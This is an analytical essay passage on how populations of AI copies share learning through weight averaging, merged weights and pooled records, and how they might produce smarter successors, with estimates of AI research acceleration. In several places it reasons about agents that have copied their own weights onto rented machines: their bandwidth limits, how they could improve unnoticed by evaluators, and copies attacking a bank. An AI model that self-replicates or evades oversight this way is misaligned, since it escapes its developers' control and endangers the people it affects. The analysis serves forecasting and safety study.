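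He gets to a million copies in two ways, first from hardware and then from demand. He estimates that the computing power used to train such a model could instead run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If training lasted at most 1.2 years, the same chips could run at least 1.5 million copies at once. On the demand side, about 13 million people a day used ChatGPT in January 2023, and at a few minutes of text each, that came to roughly 50,000 person-days of text daily. Twenty times as much use would bring the total to a million person-days daily.

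The hardware estimate doesn't include chips for training. Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computing as running the model over it once. If the copies had to share their chips with the training, about 375,000 copies could both work and learn, which gives around a thousand years of learning a day instead of 2,500. That is still a lot, and Steinhardt allows that a company could buy more chips.

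He also assumes that the copies' data can be used efficiently in parallel, relying on McCandlish and colleagues. A million copies at his speed write about 8.4 million tokens a second. The fit in *Power Lines* gives a critical batch of about ten million tokens for a model trained on a trillion tokens, though this extrapolates a formula derived from a small model. The copies would fill a critical batch every 1.2 seconds, so they would have to exchange updates about that often to get the full benefit. If they averaged their updates only once a day, the day's 730 billion tokens would yield only a single, very accurate training step.

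Pooling the records avoids this problem. A central trainer can split the day's text into about 70,000 batches and train on them one after another. Each copy then sends only a few megabytes, and only the training site needs fast connections. Steinhardt's forecast therefore seems more realistic for a company that trains on its copies' records than for copies that constantly exchange weights.

The weakest part of this calculation is the word "learning". A human-equivalent year here is a year's worth of text, which measures how much the model is exposed to. That can overstate how much it learns, because a person who spent 2,500 years answering the same questions wouldn't learn 2,500 years' worth.

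### Merged weights, and firms that reabsorb their workers

Copies can also train separately for a long time and combine their weights at the end. Each copy sends either its complete weights or the difference from the starting point, and the merge takes only a moment. If it works, the result is one model with all the skills the copies learned, and a copy of that model keeps those skills even when it is disconnected from the others.

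Simple averaging can fail, though, even when every copy has learned its task perfectly. For example, a model might have two weights and output their product, which should be 1. If one copy learns the weights 2 and 0.5 and another learns 0.5 and 2, both are exactly right, but their averaged weights, 1.25 and 1.25, give about 1.56. The copies have learned the same skill with different internal arrangements, and a mixture of the two doesn't solve the task. Copies that start from the same weights and change only slightly run less risk of this, because the effects of small enough weight changes nearly add up.

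Averaging also dilutes what individual copies learn. If one copy in a thousand has learned something, the average keeps a thousandth of its change. Adding the changes instead keeps the lesson at full strength, but it does the same for every other copy's changes, including their mistakes. Dilution is less of a problem when averaging is repeated during training, because a lesson the model still hasn't learned keeps producing a gradient at every step.

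In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines replacing Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with a central AI that he calls mega-Sundar. It constantly creates specialised, distilled copies of itself, sends them out to write code, review projects and talk to customers, and reabsorbs what they have learned. Mega-Sundar could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas a human chief executive sees only filtered reports. Patel suggests merging the copies' knowledge through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or precise edits to the weights, and doesn't expect plain averaging to work.

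Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and several parts of it rely on techniques that don't yet exist in the form he needs. For example, nobody can reliably find a lesson in one model's weights and insert it into another's without side effects. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the most speculative methods, because the company could share much of what its copies learn by pooling their records and training on them, though this is slower and less elegant. His later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), describes a simpler version, suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do jobs and a "hive mind model" learns from all of them in batches.

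If a firm like this worked, the number of copies and the quality of each would rise together. More copies would bring in more experience, which would improve the central model. A better central model would make each new copy more valuable, and the income could pay for more copies. This doesn't settle whether mega-Sundar and its workers would count as one system or many.

### Frozen weights and slow links

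Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so Hinton's averaging stops when training ends. A developer that updated a model every hour would have to test a new model every hour or let customers use an untested one. In ordinary use, copies can therefore share what they learn quickly only through shared notes, while pooled experience has to wait for the next version.

An agent that has copied its own weights to other machines has no developer to freeze them, but bandwidth limits how quickly the copies can share what they learn. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full set of gradients takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, sending the gradients takes a little over three hours, and receiving the average takes as long again. The copies could take fewer than four training steps a day, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about seven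 years. Inside a data centre with links of 400 gigabits per second, each transfer would take about three seconds.

The usual way to train over slow links is to let each group of machines take many steps alone, then exchange the accumulated changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, 10,000 steps would need 20 exchanges, or about five days of transfers. But after the first step the copies no longer have the same weights, so they are no longer exactly equivalent to one large learner. The more steps they take alone, the more the exchange resembles merging separately trained models, with the same problems.

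The copies could also leave the main weights unchanged and train a small add-on. *Continual Learning Exam* describes such methods, which were developed to add new knowledge without overwriting the old. An add-on with a thousandth as many weights would be 140 megabytes and take 11 seconds to send over the slow link. It could hold less than the full weights, but widely scattered copies might well accept that.

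Training the copies still requires enough hardware, because each machine has to hold the model and compute gradients, which takes considerably more memory than running the model. If an agent can only afford machines barely large enough to run a copy, its copies could still share notes, but they couldn't train.

### Which lessons are worth sharing

Copies that do the same work will mostly learn the same things, so Patel expects a company to gain less from each one it adds. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies.

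Adding copies keeps helping up to larger numbers when many rare situations matter. If one copy in a million meets a situation each month, the chance that at least one copy meets it in a month is about 0.1% with a thousand copies and 63% with a million. Such situations may hardly matter in consulting. But in aviation or medicine, a system that has already handled the common cases has mostly rare ones left to learn from, so adding copies could stay useful even when there are already very many.

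The formula for correlated votes also applies to lessons, because the copies' updates can share errors, for example if all their users are in one country or one line of business. If the correlation between errors is just 0.001, a million copies provide about as much information as a thousand copies with uncorrelated errors.

Overlap is also a problem in shared notes, because an agent can read only a few before each task. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) observes that redundant notes can take up that limited space. Its system, ShareMem, therefore refines each user's experience locally before adding it to the shared pool.

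The opposite problem is that some lessons are useless to other copies. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. But the model would have to learn how one lab prepares its slides, and other labs prepare theirs differently. *MemCo* (2026) argues more generally that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment and the decision it faces, so its system keeps local knowledge separate from what it shares.

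Sharing therefore helps most with lessons that few copies come across but many need. The skill about checking for a missing file is a fairly good example. Much of what a human employee learns in the first year, such as whom to ask and what a particular client dislikes, is not this kind of lesson.

Lessons can also interfere with one another. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, an effect they called catastrophic interference. Conflicts are more likely with many copies because they learn in different places. If one copy works for a company that stores prices in cents and another for a company that stores them in dollars, their updates pull the same weights in opposite directions, and the average of the two updates may be useless to both companies.

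Training on all the old and new lessons at once reduces the overwriting, but it requires keeping the old data, which is often infeasible in predictive maintenance. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied how Bosch could predict when its machines would need maintenance. Over five years, Bosch had 25 product configurations and far too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed to prevent forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. This is a narrow prediction task, and a general assistant has many more abilities to lose.

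Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He has a stake in being right, because he cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

### How far continual learning has come

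Continual learning means improving from experience while keeping earlier abilities. Copies need it to have anything worth sharing, and tests so far show that agents can do it to some extent.

Measuring it is harder than it sounds, because a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system on the same problems twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. They then divided the difference by the largest gain still possible:

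gain = (score with experience − fresh score) / (maximum score − fresh score)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 25%, or 15 of the 60 points it could have gained. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure table names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some of the data changes format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

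The best system in the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad it maintained itself had a gain of 18.2%. A system called ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% and cost the most to run. The agents often read too much into their latest observations, or held on to early mistakes despite corrective feedback.

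One agent can keep its whole history in its context window, but a thousand copies that write at human speed produce 730 million tokens a day, far more than any context window can hold. The copies have to rely on summaries and searches to share what they learn, and Asawa and colleagues found weaker results with these methods. Newer, more capable models may write better notes, and Fable 5's larger benefit from memory suggests that such models also make better use of notes.

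*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tested more recent models on work from 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The models' weights stayed frozen, but agents could keep notes and skills from task to task. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. When agents that failed got feedback and a second try, the median system's completion rate rose by 5.3 percentage points.

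Unlike the gain measure, these scores don't isolate learning. An agent that fails the first level never reaches the other four, however well it might have learned from them, and a second try would help somewhat even without feedback. Still, an employee who completed under a quarter of such assignments would have little to share with the other copies.

The exam also has five tiers for how independently an agent learns. At the lowest, the agent follows fixed rules about what to remember. Higher up, it decides this for itself, and at the top it chooses its own research problems. The exam places current products such as Codex in the lowest tier, with signs of the second. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) has begun to test whether agents that do machine-learning research carry lessons from one project to the next, which is closer to the upper tiers.

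In December 2025 Patel predicted that within a year AI companies would release something they would call continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He expects progress to be gradual, as it was with models' ability to learn from examples in their context, so he doesn't think the first company to make headway will pull far ahead of the rest. Its rivals would see the feature in use, work out how it was done, and improve on it before the first company's copies had learned enough to make its lead permanent.

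## How a population of copies can produce a smarter system

Copies that average their weight updates become a better model. A population whose members never change could still build a separate, better model, much as a company develops a product. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which covers what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also covers what it can do by first building other systems or tools. Flight is outside our direct reach because we have no wings, but it is within our indirect reach because we can build aeroplanes.

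According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A collective superintelligence could assign an enormous research staff to designing better minds, and a speed superintelligence could do thousands of years of design work in a few days. A quality superintelligence could presumably make copies and faster chips easily. If Bostrom is right, all three forms could eventually do the same tasks, though they would differ in the time and resources they needed.

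His claim covers only systems that already far outperform us, so it doesn't follow that any large group can build something smarter than its members. Chimpanzees, for example, don't design smarter chimpanzees. A population of apes did once give rise to a smarter species, but this happened through millions of years of natural selection, not deliberate effort by the apes.

The claim limits the second premise of the separating argument, that a population gains only collective ability from numbers. The premise may hold for what the population can do directly, but it fails for what the population can go on to build. Still, a breeder with a thousand horses is more likely to breed a very fast one than a breeder with ten, and that doesn't make the herd a fast horse. Similarly, a large enough population of copies might soon produce a smarter AI without being one itself, so the definitions of collective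 and quality superintelligence can stay distinct.

### Training on the best attempts

One way to turn numbers into quality is to train a model on the best of its own attempts:

1. Many copies attempt each of a set of problems.
2. A checker or a search picks out the best attempts.
3. The developer trains the model on those attempts, so that it produces similar answers at the first try. This is a form of distillation, because one model learns to reproduce alone what a group of copies achieved.
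4. New copies run the new weights and attempt harder problems.

Suppose an easy problem needs a trick that the model finds once in a thousand attempts, and a hard problem needs the same trick twice, so the model solves it once in a million attempts. If each copy makes one attempt, it takes about three million copies to have a 95% chance that at least one solves the hard problem, but only about three thousand for the easy one. If training on the easy problem's solution makes the model use the trick half the time, it solves the hard problem in one attempt out of four, and eleven copies are enough for a 95% chance. Researchers dispute whether such training adds abilities or makes rare successes common, but repeating the process can make progress either way, because each round makes the successes needed for the next round less rare.

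DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example. It started with the rules of the game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move in its practice games, the program searched ahead by running 800 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to evaluate the positions it reached and looking more closely at the moves that kept doing well. The move chosen by this search was usually better than the one the network alone rated highest. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimate closer to the actual result of the game. The next games used the improved network, so the search found better moves again.

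Running many copies in parallel made training by self-play fast. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play 44 million practice games of chess in about nine hours, which would have taken one chip about five years. But the chips only supplied the games. Search found better moves than the network did alone, the rules of chess determined who won, and a separate training process changed the network's weights.

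Results from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero, show how much of this improvement ends up in a single network. When the final network chose moves without any search, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. That was nearly as strong as an earlier DeepMind program that had beaten the European champion, which did use search and was rated 3,144. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so search still added much that training had not captured.

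Go and chess have rules that settle who won. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a related loop, called iterated amplification, for questions where nobody can easily check the answer. As he described it in a 2018 paper with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, a person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer those, the person combines their answers, and training teaches the model to give the combined answer straight away. If Aₙ is the model after n rounds and H is the person,

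Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

For example, suppose a machine shuffles a deck in exactly the same way every time, and we want to know where the top card ends up after 64 shuffles. At first the model can only follow a card through one shuffle. A person asks one copy where the card goes after the first shuffle, then asks another copy where a card in that position goes next. After training on many of these two-shuffle results, the model can follow two shuffles in one step. Another round of training lets it follow four, and after six rounds it can answer the original question in one step. Without the training, someone would have to ask 64 questions one after another, and extra copies wouldn't help because each question depends on the previous answer.

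Christiano and his colleagues tested the method on simple algorithmic problems, including one much like this, and the model learned to solve them without seeing the right answers. But small errors can build up if nobody catches and corrects them. A model that is right about a single shuffle 99% of the time would then be right about 64 in a row only about 53% of the time.

### Improvement with the design unchanged

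Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into genetic, memetic and cooperative mechanisms, which differ in what has to change for the system to improve. In this table, "design" means the code, training method and chips.

| Mechanism | What gets better | Design | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Code, training methods or chips | New | Usually new |
| Memetic | Reusable material, such as proofs, tools and notes | Same | Same if agents look the material up, new if a model trains on it |
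| Cooperative | The division of labour | Same | Same |

AlphaZero is their example of memetic improvement, and iterated amplification works similarly, with some cooperation inside each round.

The cooperative mechanism is the furthest from what people usually mean by self-improvement. Suppose a hundred copies find a division of labour that lets eighty of them do the work of all hundred. The other twenty can take on more specialised jobs, which may save still more work. Each gain helps to produce the next, so the process is recursive, but a copy tested alone would score the same as it did at the start. The savings probably run out eventually, because not every job is worth splitting further.

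A population that can't redesign itself can still make memetic and cooperative improvements. An agent that has spread to rented machines might not know how to build a better model, but its copies could still write better tools for one another and organise themselves more efficiently. An evaluator who looked only for changes to code or weights would miss these improvements. The gains might be modest, though, since today's agents often make poor use of notes and specialisation.

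### Copies as researchers

Copies can also do AI research and design a better successor (the genetic mechanism). Adding researchers usually brings diminishing returns, because some duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include this effect in a model of AI progress. They work with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a simple version of their model, software improves at the rate

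g = L^α × C^(1−α) × S^(−β), with L = v × N^λ

up to a constant. N is the number of copies doing research, v is how fast each one thinks, and L is the resulting research effort. C is the computing power available for experiments, α is the relative importance of research effort compared with experiments, and S is how good the software already is. The exponent β makes each further improvement harder to find.

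The parallelisation exponent λ determines how much extra copies are worth. If λ is 1, twice as many copies do twice as much useful research, and if λ is 0, extra copies are useless. Speed has no such exponent, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast gets twice as much done without getting in anyone's way. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the effects are:

| Change | Research effort | Pace of progress, with experiments limited to the same computing power |
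|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many copies | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times the speed | 100 times | 10 times |
| Both | 1,000 times | 32 times |

Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6. In their example, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. The extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast, and the faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15 times.

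This formula predicts larger gains from very large populations than Amdahl's law does. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a task has to happen in sequence, 100 copies speed it up about ninefold, close to the tenfold gain in the table, but even 10,000 copies can't speed it up more than tenfold. Under this formula with λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies would do a hundred times as much research. That estimate may be reasonable for a whole field, where additional researchers can start new projects, but it is less so for a single discovery that depends on a chain of earlier ones.

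Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. Human experience is a doubtful guide to it. Copies of one model are more alike than human colleagues, so they may duplicate more work, which would lower λ. But they can also share results easily and don't compete for credit, which would raise it. A company could estimate λ by giving the same research problems to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies with the same experiment budget and comparing how much they achieve.

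The model contains a feedback loop when better software increases research effort. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, better software works like extra copies, so N grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β). Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which make the exponent 0.05, so each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. If only λ changes, to 0.5, the exponent is zero and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. A small change in the estimate of how well copies work in parallel can therefore determine whether progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden would probably object to changing λ alone. Their evidence is mainly about r, the ratio λα/β, so they would want to lower the estimate of β along with λ.

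If AI fully automates AI research, they estimate about a 60% chance that it compresses more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Davidson and Houlden's model measures software in copies, so an improvement that makes AI smarter counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This makes the pace of research easier to estimate, but it assumes that every improvement in quality is equivalent to some number of extra copies. That assumption would fail for any discovery that no affordable number of weaker copies could make. They note that their model leaves out the possibility that smarter AI brings qualitatively new forms of progress.

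### Estimates from Anthropic and Google

The most detailed evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

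The main public measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and even people with access can find it hard to tell when a company has crossed a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks the models may already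 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in research effort. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to work out how much larger. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Progress also depends on training compute, whose growth hasn't sped up, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers have also been using up the easier ideas faster, so she estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the figure at about twelve.

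Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, and doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, getting ten times the research effort from copies alone, at unchanged speed and quality, would require the equivalent of about 46 colleagues for each researcher if λ is 0.6, and 100 if it is 0.5. METR's public figures don't show how much of the help came from the number of copies, how much from their speed and how much from better models.

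The assessment therefore supports part of Bostrom's claim. Copies of existing models seem to be helping a lot to produce better ones, but people are still essential. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR about early signs that this may change soon.

In the same month, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, with AI automating some components while humans remained involved. Decrypt reported in October that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Speeding up one component doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process,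 for the same reason that adding copies can't shorten the serial part of a task.

In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can happen without measurably raising the overall pace. Google's position may also have changed between October and November. Either way, one sentence in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured index.

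The difference between the companies could be real, since their models, staff and ways of working differ, or it could come from measurement. Bot Mutiny notes METR's suggestion that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Running the same test on both companies' internal models over the same period would help separate these possibilities.

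### What copying leaves out

A larger population of copies can produce more attempts and ideas. Turning these into a smarter system also requires a way to recognise the good ones, computing power to test and train on them, and achievable improvements left to find.

Training on the best attempts works only as well as the selection. Suppose a share p of the attempts are right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. If training makes the model give right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones, its new success rate p′ satisfies

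p′/(1 − p′) = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, where t is the share of right answers the checker accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the model starts at 1% and the checker accepts every right answer and a random tenth of the wrong ones, the success rate rises to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. Even a fairly poor checker is good enough if its mistakes in each round are independent of its earlier ones.

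Real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes. A faulty program that passes the tests once will pass them again. Suppose the checker always accepts the same tenth of the wrong answers. The first round still raises success to 9%, but after that the model's only wrong answers are ones the checker accepts, so neither further rounds nor more copies would raise success any further.

A proof checker avoids this problem, so the loop should work especially well in mathematics. Experiments and benchmarks measure progress in AI research less reliably. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. Judging whether an unusual research idea deserves a year of work is harder still, and adding copies to a population with poor judgement doesn't improve its judgement.

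Experiments also need computing power, and copies compete for it. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, if researchers and experiments share a fixed number of chips, progress is fastest when the share that runs the researchers is

λα / (λα + 1 − α)

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, that is one third. If the owner instead used 90% of the chips to run copies, there would be 2.7 times as many researchers, but progress would be half as fast because only 10% of the chips would be left for experiments. An agent that used all the chips it could rent to run more copies of itself could slow its own improvement in this way.

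How much this matters depends on α, which is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. With α = 0.5, the formula gives a 68% slowdown. An α of about 0.78 would match the researchers' guess and raise the best share for running copies to nearly two thirds. Smaller or better-chosen experiments could have a similar effect.

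Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of potential bottlenecks. He thinks, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation, that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

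The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical about where such loops lead. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. New drugs approved per billion dollars of research in the United States fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the density of their chips between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each unit of research achieved only an eighteenth as much as in 1971. AIs doing research may be better than people at keeping track of existing knowledge, but Thorstad argues that progress slows because the easier discoveries have already been made, and replacing human researchers won't change that.

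He mainly argues against the idea of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to slow such growth into an S-shaped curve well before that point, though they say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

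Davidson and Houlden also assume that ideas get harder to find and that there is a limit to how good software can become. In their model, r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up as long as r is above 1, because AI's growing contribution then outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4 to include other kinds of improvement, then lower it, partly because computing power would no longer be growing. Several of these adjustments are educated guesses, so the estimate is only weak evidence that r is above 1.

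The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence that AI's help can stay ahead of the rising difficulty of research for a while. Cotra argues that this help must keep growing just to sustain a faster pace, and METR estimates that the faster pace has lasted about a year. That is a short time at one company, and progress could still be following an S-shaped curve that hasn't flattened yet. But Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A population of copies doesn't have to go far beyond it to train a successor smarter than any of its members.

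## When many copies count as one system

Suppose a company sells answers to tax questions. At first, one copy of a model answers each question, and 60% of the answers are right. Later, twenty copies work on each question and compare notes, and 80% of the answers are right. An engineer who tests the copies one at a time still measures 60%, so she calls the gain collective. A customer who sees only one answer per question thinks the service has become smarter.

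The engineer and the customer can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to count as the system. If each copy is a system, adding copies increases only collective ability, more or less by definition. If the whole service is one system, the same gain can look like better thinking, even though the model's weights are the same.

Whether a system improves itself also depends on what we count as one system. In a note to his book, Bostrom considers an AI that is good at enhancing a second system, which in turn is good at enhancing the AI. He suggests treating both as parts of one larger system, which improves itself even though neither part does.

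Bostrom also thought that a collective superintelligence might become a quality superintelligence. In the book's third chapter, *Forms of Superintelligence*, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He calls MegaEarth a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. If its inhabitants kept finding better ways to work together, he writes, they might eventually form "a unified intellect", which would be a quality superintelligence. He means that it would function as one mind, and he leaves open whether it would be conscious. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he asks whether the internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect".

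Bostrom's forms of superintelligence are hard to use for separating copying from self-improvement, because an AI that copied itself and connected the copies closely enough could reach the quality form without improving its model. Bostrom doesn't specify how closely the copies would need to be connected.

### Connecting a thousand copies

Imagine a company with a thousand warehouses. A dishonest manager has listed some pallets in two warehouses' records to inflate the value of the company's stock. Each warehouse's records look normal on their own. An auditor assigns one copy of a model to each warehouse, then connects the copies more and more closely without changing their weights.

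1. **No contact.** Each copy reads its own records and finds nothing wrong. Assigning more copies to each warehouse wouldn't help.
2. **Messages.** A copy that finds a pallet suspicious, perhaps because it arrived on a public holiday, can ask the others whether they have it too. The group catches the few false entries that happen to look odd.
3. **Shared memory.** Every copy enters its pallet numbers in a common database and searches for duplicates. The group catches all the false entries.
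4. **Shared internal states.** Each copy can use the numbers that the others compute as they read, as if it had read their records itself. When it comes to a pallet in Leeds, it recognises the one in Hull without a message or a search.

The group improves most between the first and third steps, going from catching nothing to catching everything. Yet few people would say that a database had turned a thousand minds into one. A thousand clerks with a spreadsheet could get the same results, and so could one copy reading all the records in turn, though much more slowly.

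The fourth step, sharing internal states, saves the Leeds copy work but gives it no information that wasn't in the text of the Hull records. A copy's internal states depend only on its weights and its context, so the Leeds copy could compute the same states itself if it received the records as text. The step still seems more like the creation of a single mind than the earlier steps do, because the Leeds copy simply recognises the pallet.

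Saving the work could still matter a lot in practice. A thousand warehouses' records might not fit in one copy's context, and some problems may require a thinker to consider everything together. Bostrom expects the problems that defeat loosely integrated collectives to have many interdependencies and no steps that anyone can check separately. Devising a military strategy might be such a problem, though finding duplicate pallets isn't. If closely connected copies could solve such problems and loosely connected ones couldn't, the case for calling the connected group one mind would be stronger.

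The budget-relative test for quality sets a different boundary. Under this test, the owner of the older model can organise its copies in any way. If that includes linking their internal states, a group of unchanged copies can never be better in quality than the model it runs. The result could change at a fifth step, if the auditor trained the connected copies together and rewarded them only for the group's answer. The copies might then learn to use one another's states in ways the original model couldn't, but their weights would differ from the original's.

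Drawing the line there helps to separate copying from self-improvement, because the test is whether anyone has changed the model. Bostrom might well object that a thousand unchanged copies could have merged into a superintelligent mind and the test would show no gain in quality. Whether the copies had become such a mind would hardly matter to a bank they were attacking.

### Many lines of reasoning, one answer

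Some AI systems already explore several lines of reasoning in parallel and return one answer. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) gives a simple definition. For an input x, a model independently writes N outputs, y¹ to yᴺ, and a function F combines them into a final answer:

ŷ = F(y¹, …, yᴺ)

F could be, for example, a majority vote or a reward model that picks the best output. *OPE* (2026) describes two kinds of methods. Some select one path, while others combine information from all the paths, sometimes by having the model merge them into one conclusion.

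If a model's reasoning paths run separately to the end and a vote then picks the answer, this is the repeated sampling that copies can already do, presented to the user as one answer. A method in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) is harder to classify. It prompts the model to branch whenever a step might benefit from several perspectives. The model writes at least two paths that don't refer to each other, summarises what they have shown, and continues from the summary. It can branch many times before its final answer, and a path might be only a few lines long. A person who tries two ways of solving an equation before choosing one does something similar, and we count her as one thinker.

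Bostrom says in a note that collective intelligence means parallel work by intelligent, autonomous agents, and doesn't include low-level parallel computing. A brain emulation that runs on many processors may be a speed superintelligence, but it isn't a collective. By that rule, a path that works for an hour with its own tools is probably a member of a collective, while a path of two lines is part of one mind's reasoning. Paths can be any length in between, though, and the software may run them all the same way.

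Genewein and colleagues count extra parallel computing as a way to increase an AI's internal processing speed. Someone who counts the parallel paths as agents might instead call the same procedure collective intelligence, and a user who notices only that the answers have improved might call it quality.

Counting many copies as one system can make test scores misleading. If a company's new model explores sixteen paths per question and its old one explored only one, the new model's higher score may come from the model, the extra paths, or both. An evaluator could find out by running each model with one path and with sixteen. If the old model does as well as the new one when both use sixteen paths, the higher score on that test came from the extra paths.

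### Possible criteria

There are several ways to decide whether a group of copies is one system, and they disagree even about familiar cases.

| Criterion | Copies serving unrelated customers | A well-run company | Parallel paths within one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared memory | No | Partly | Before branching and after merging |
| Shared goals | Only very general ones | Mostly | Yes |
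| High bandwidth | No | No | Not while the paths are separate |
| Group agency | No | Yes, on List and Pettit's account | Arguably, until the answer is finished |

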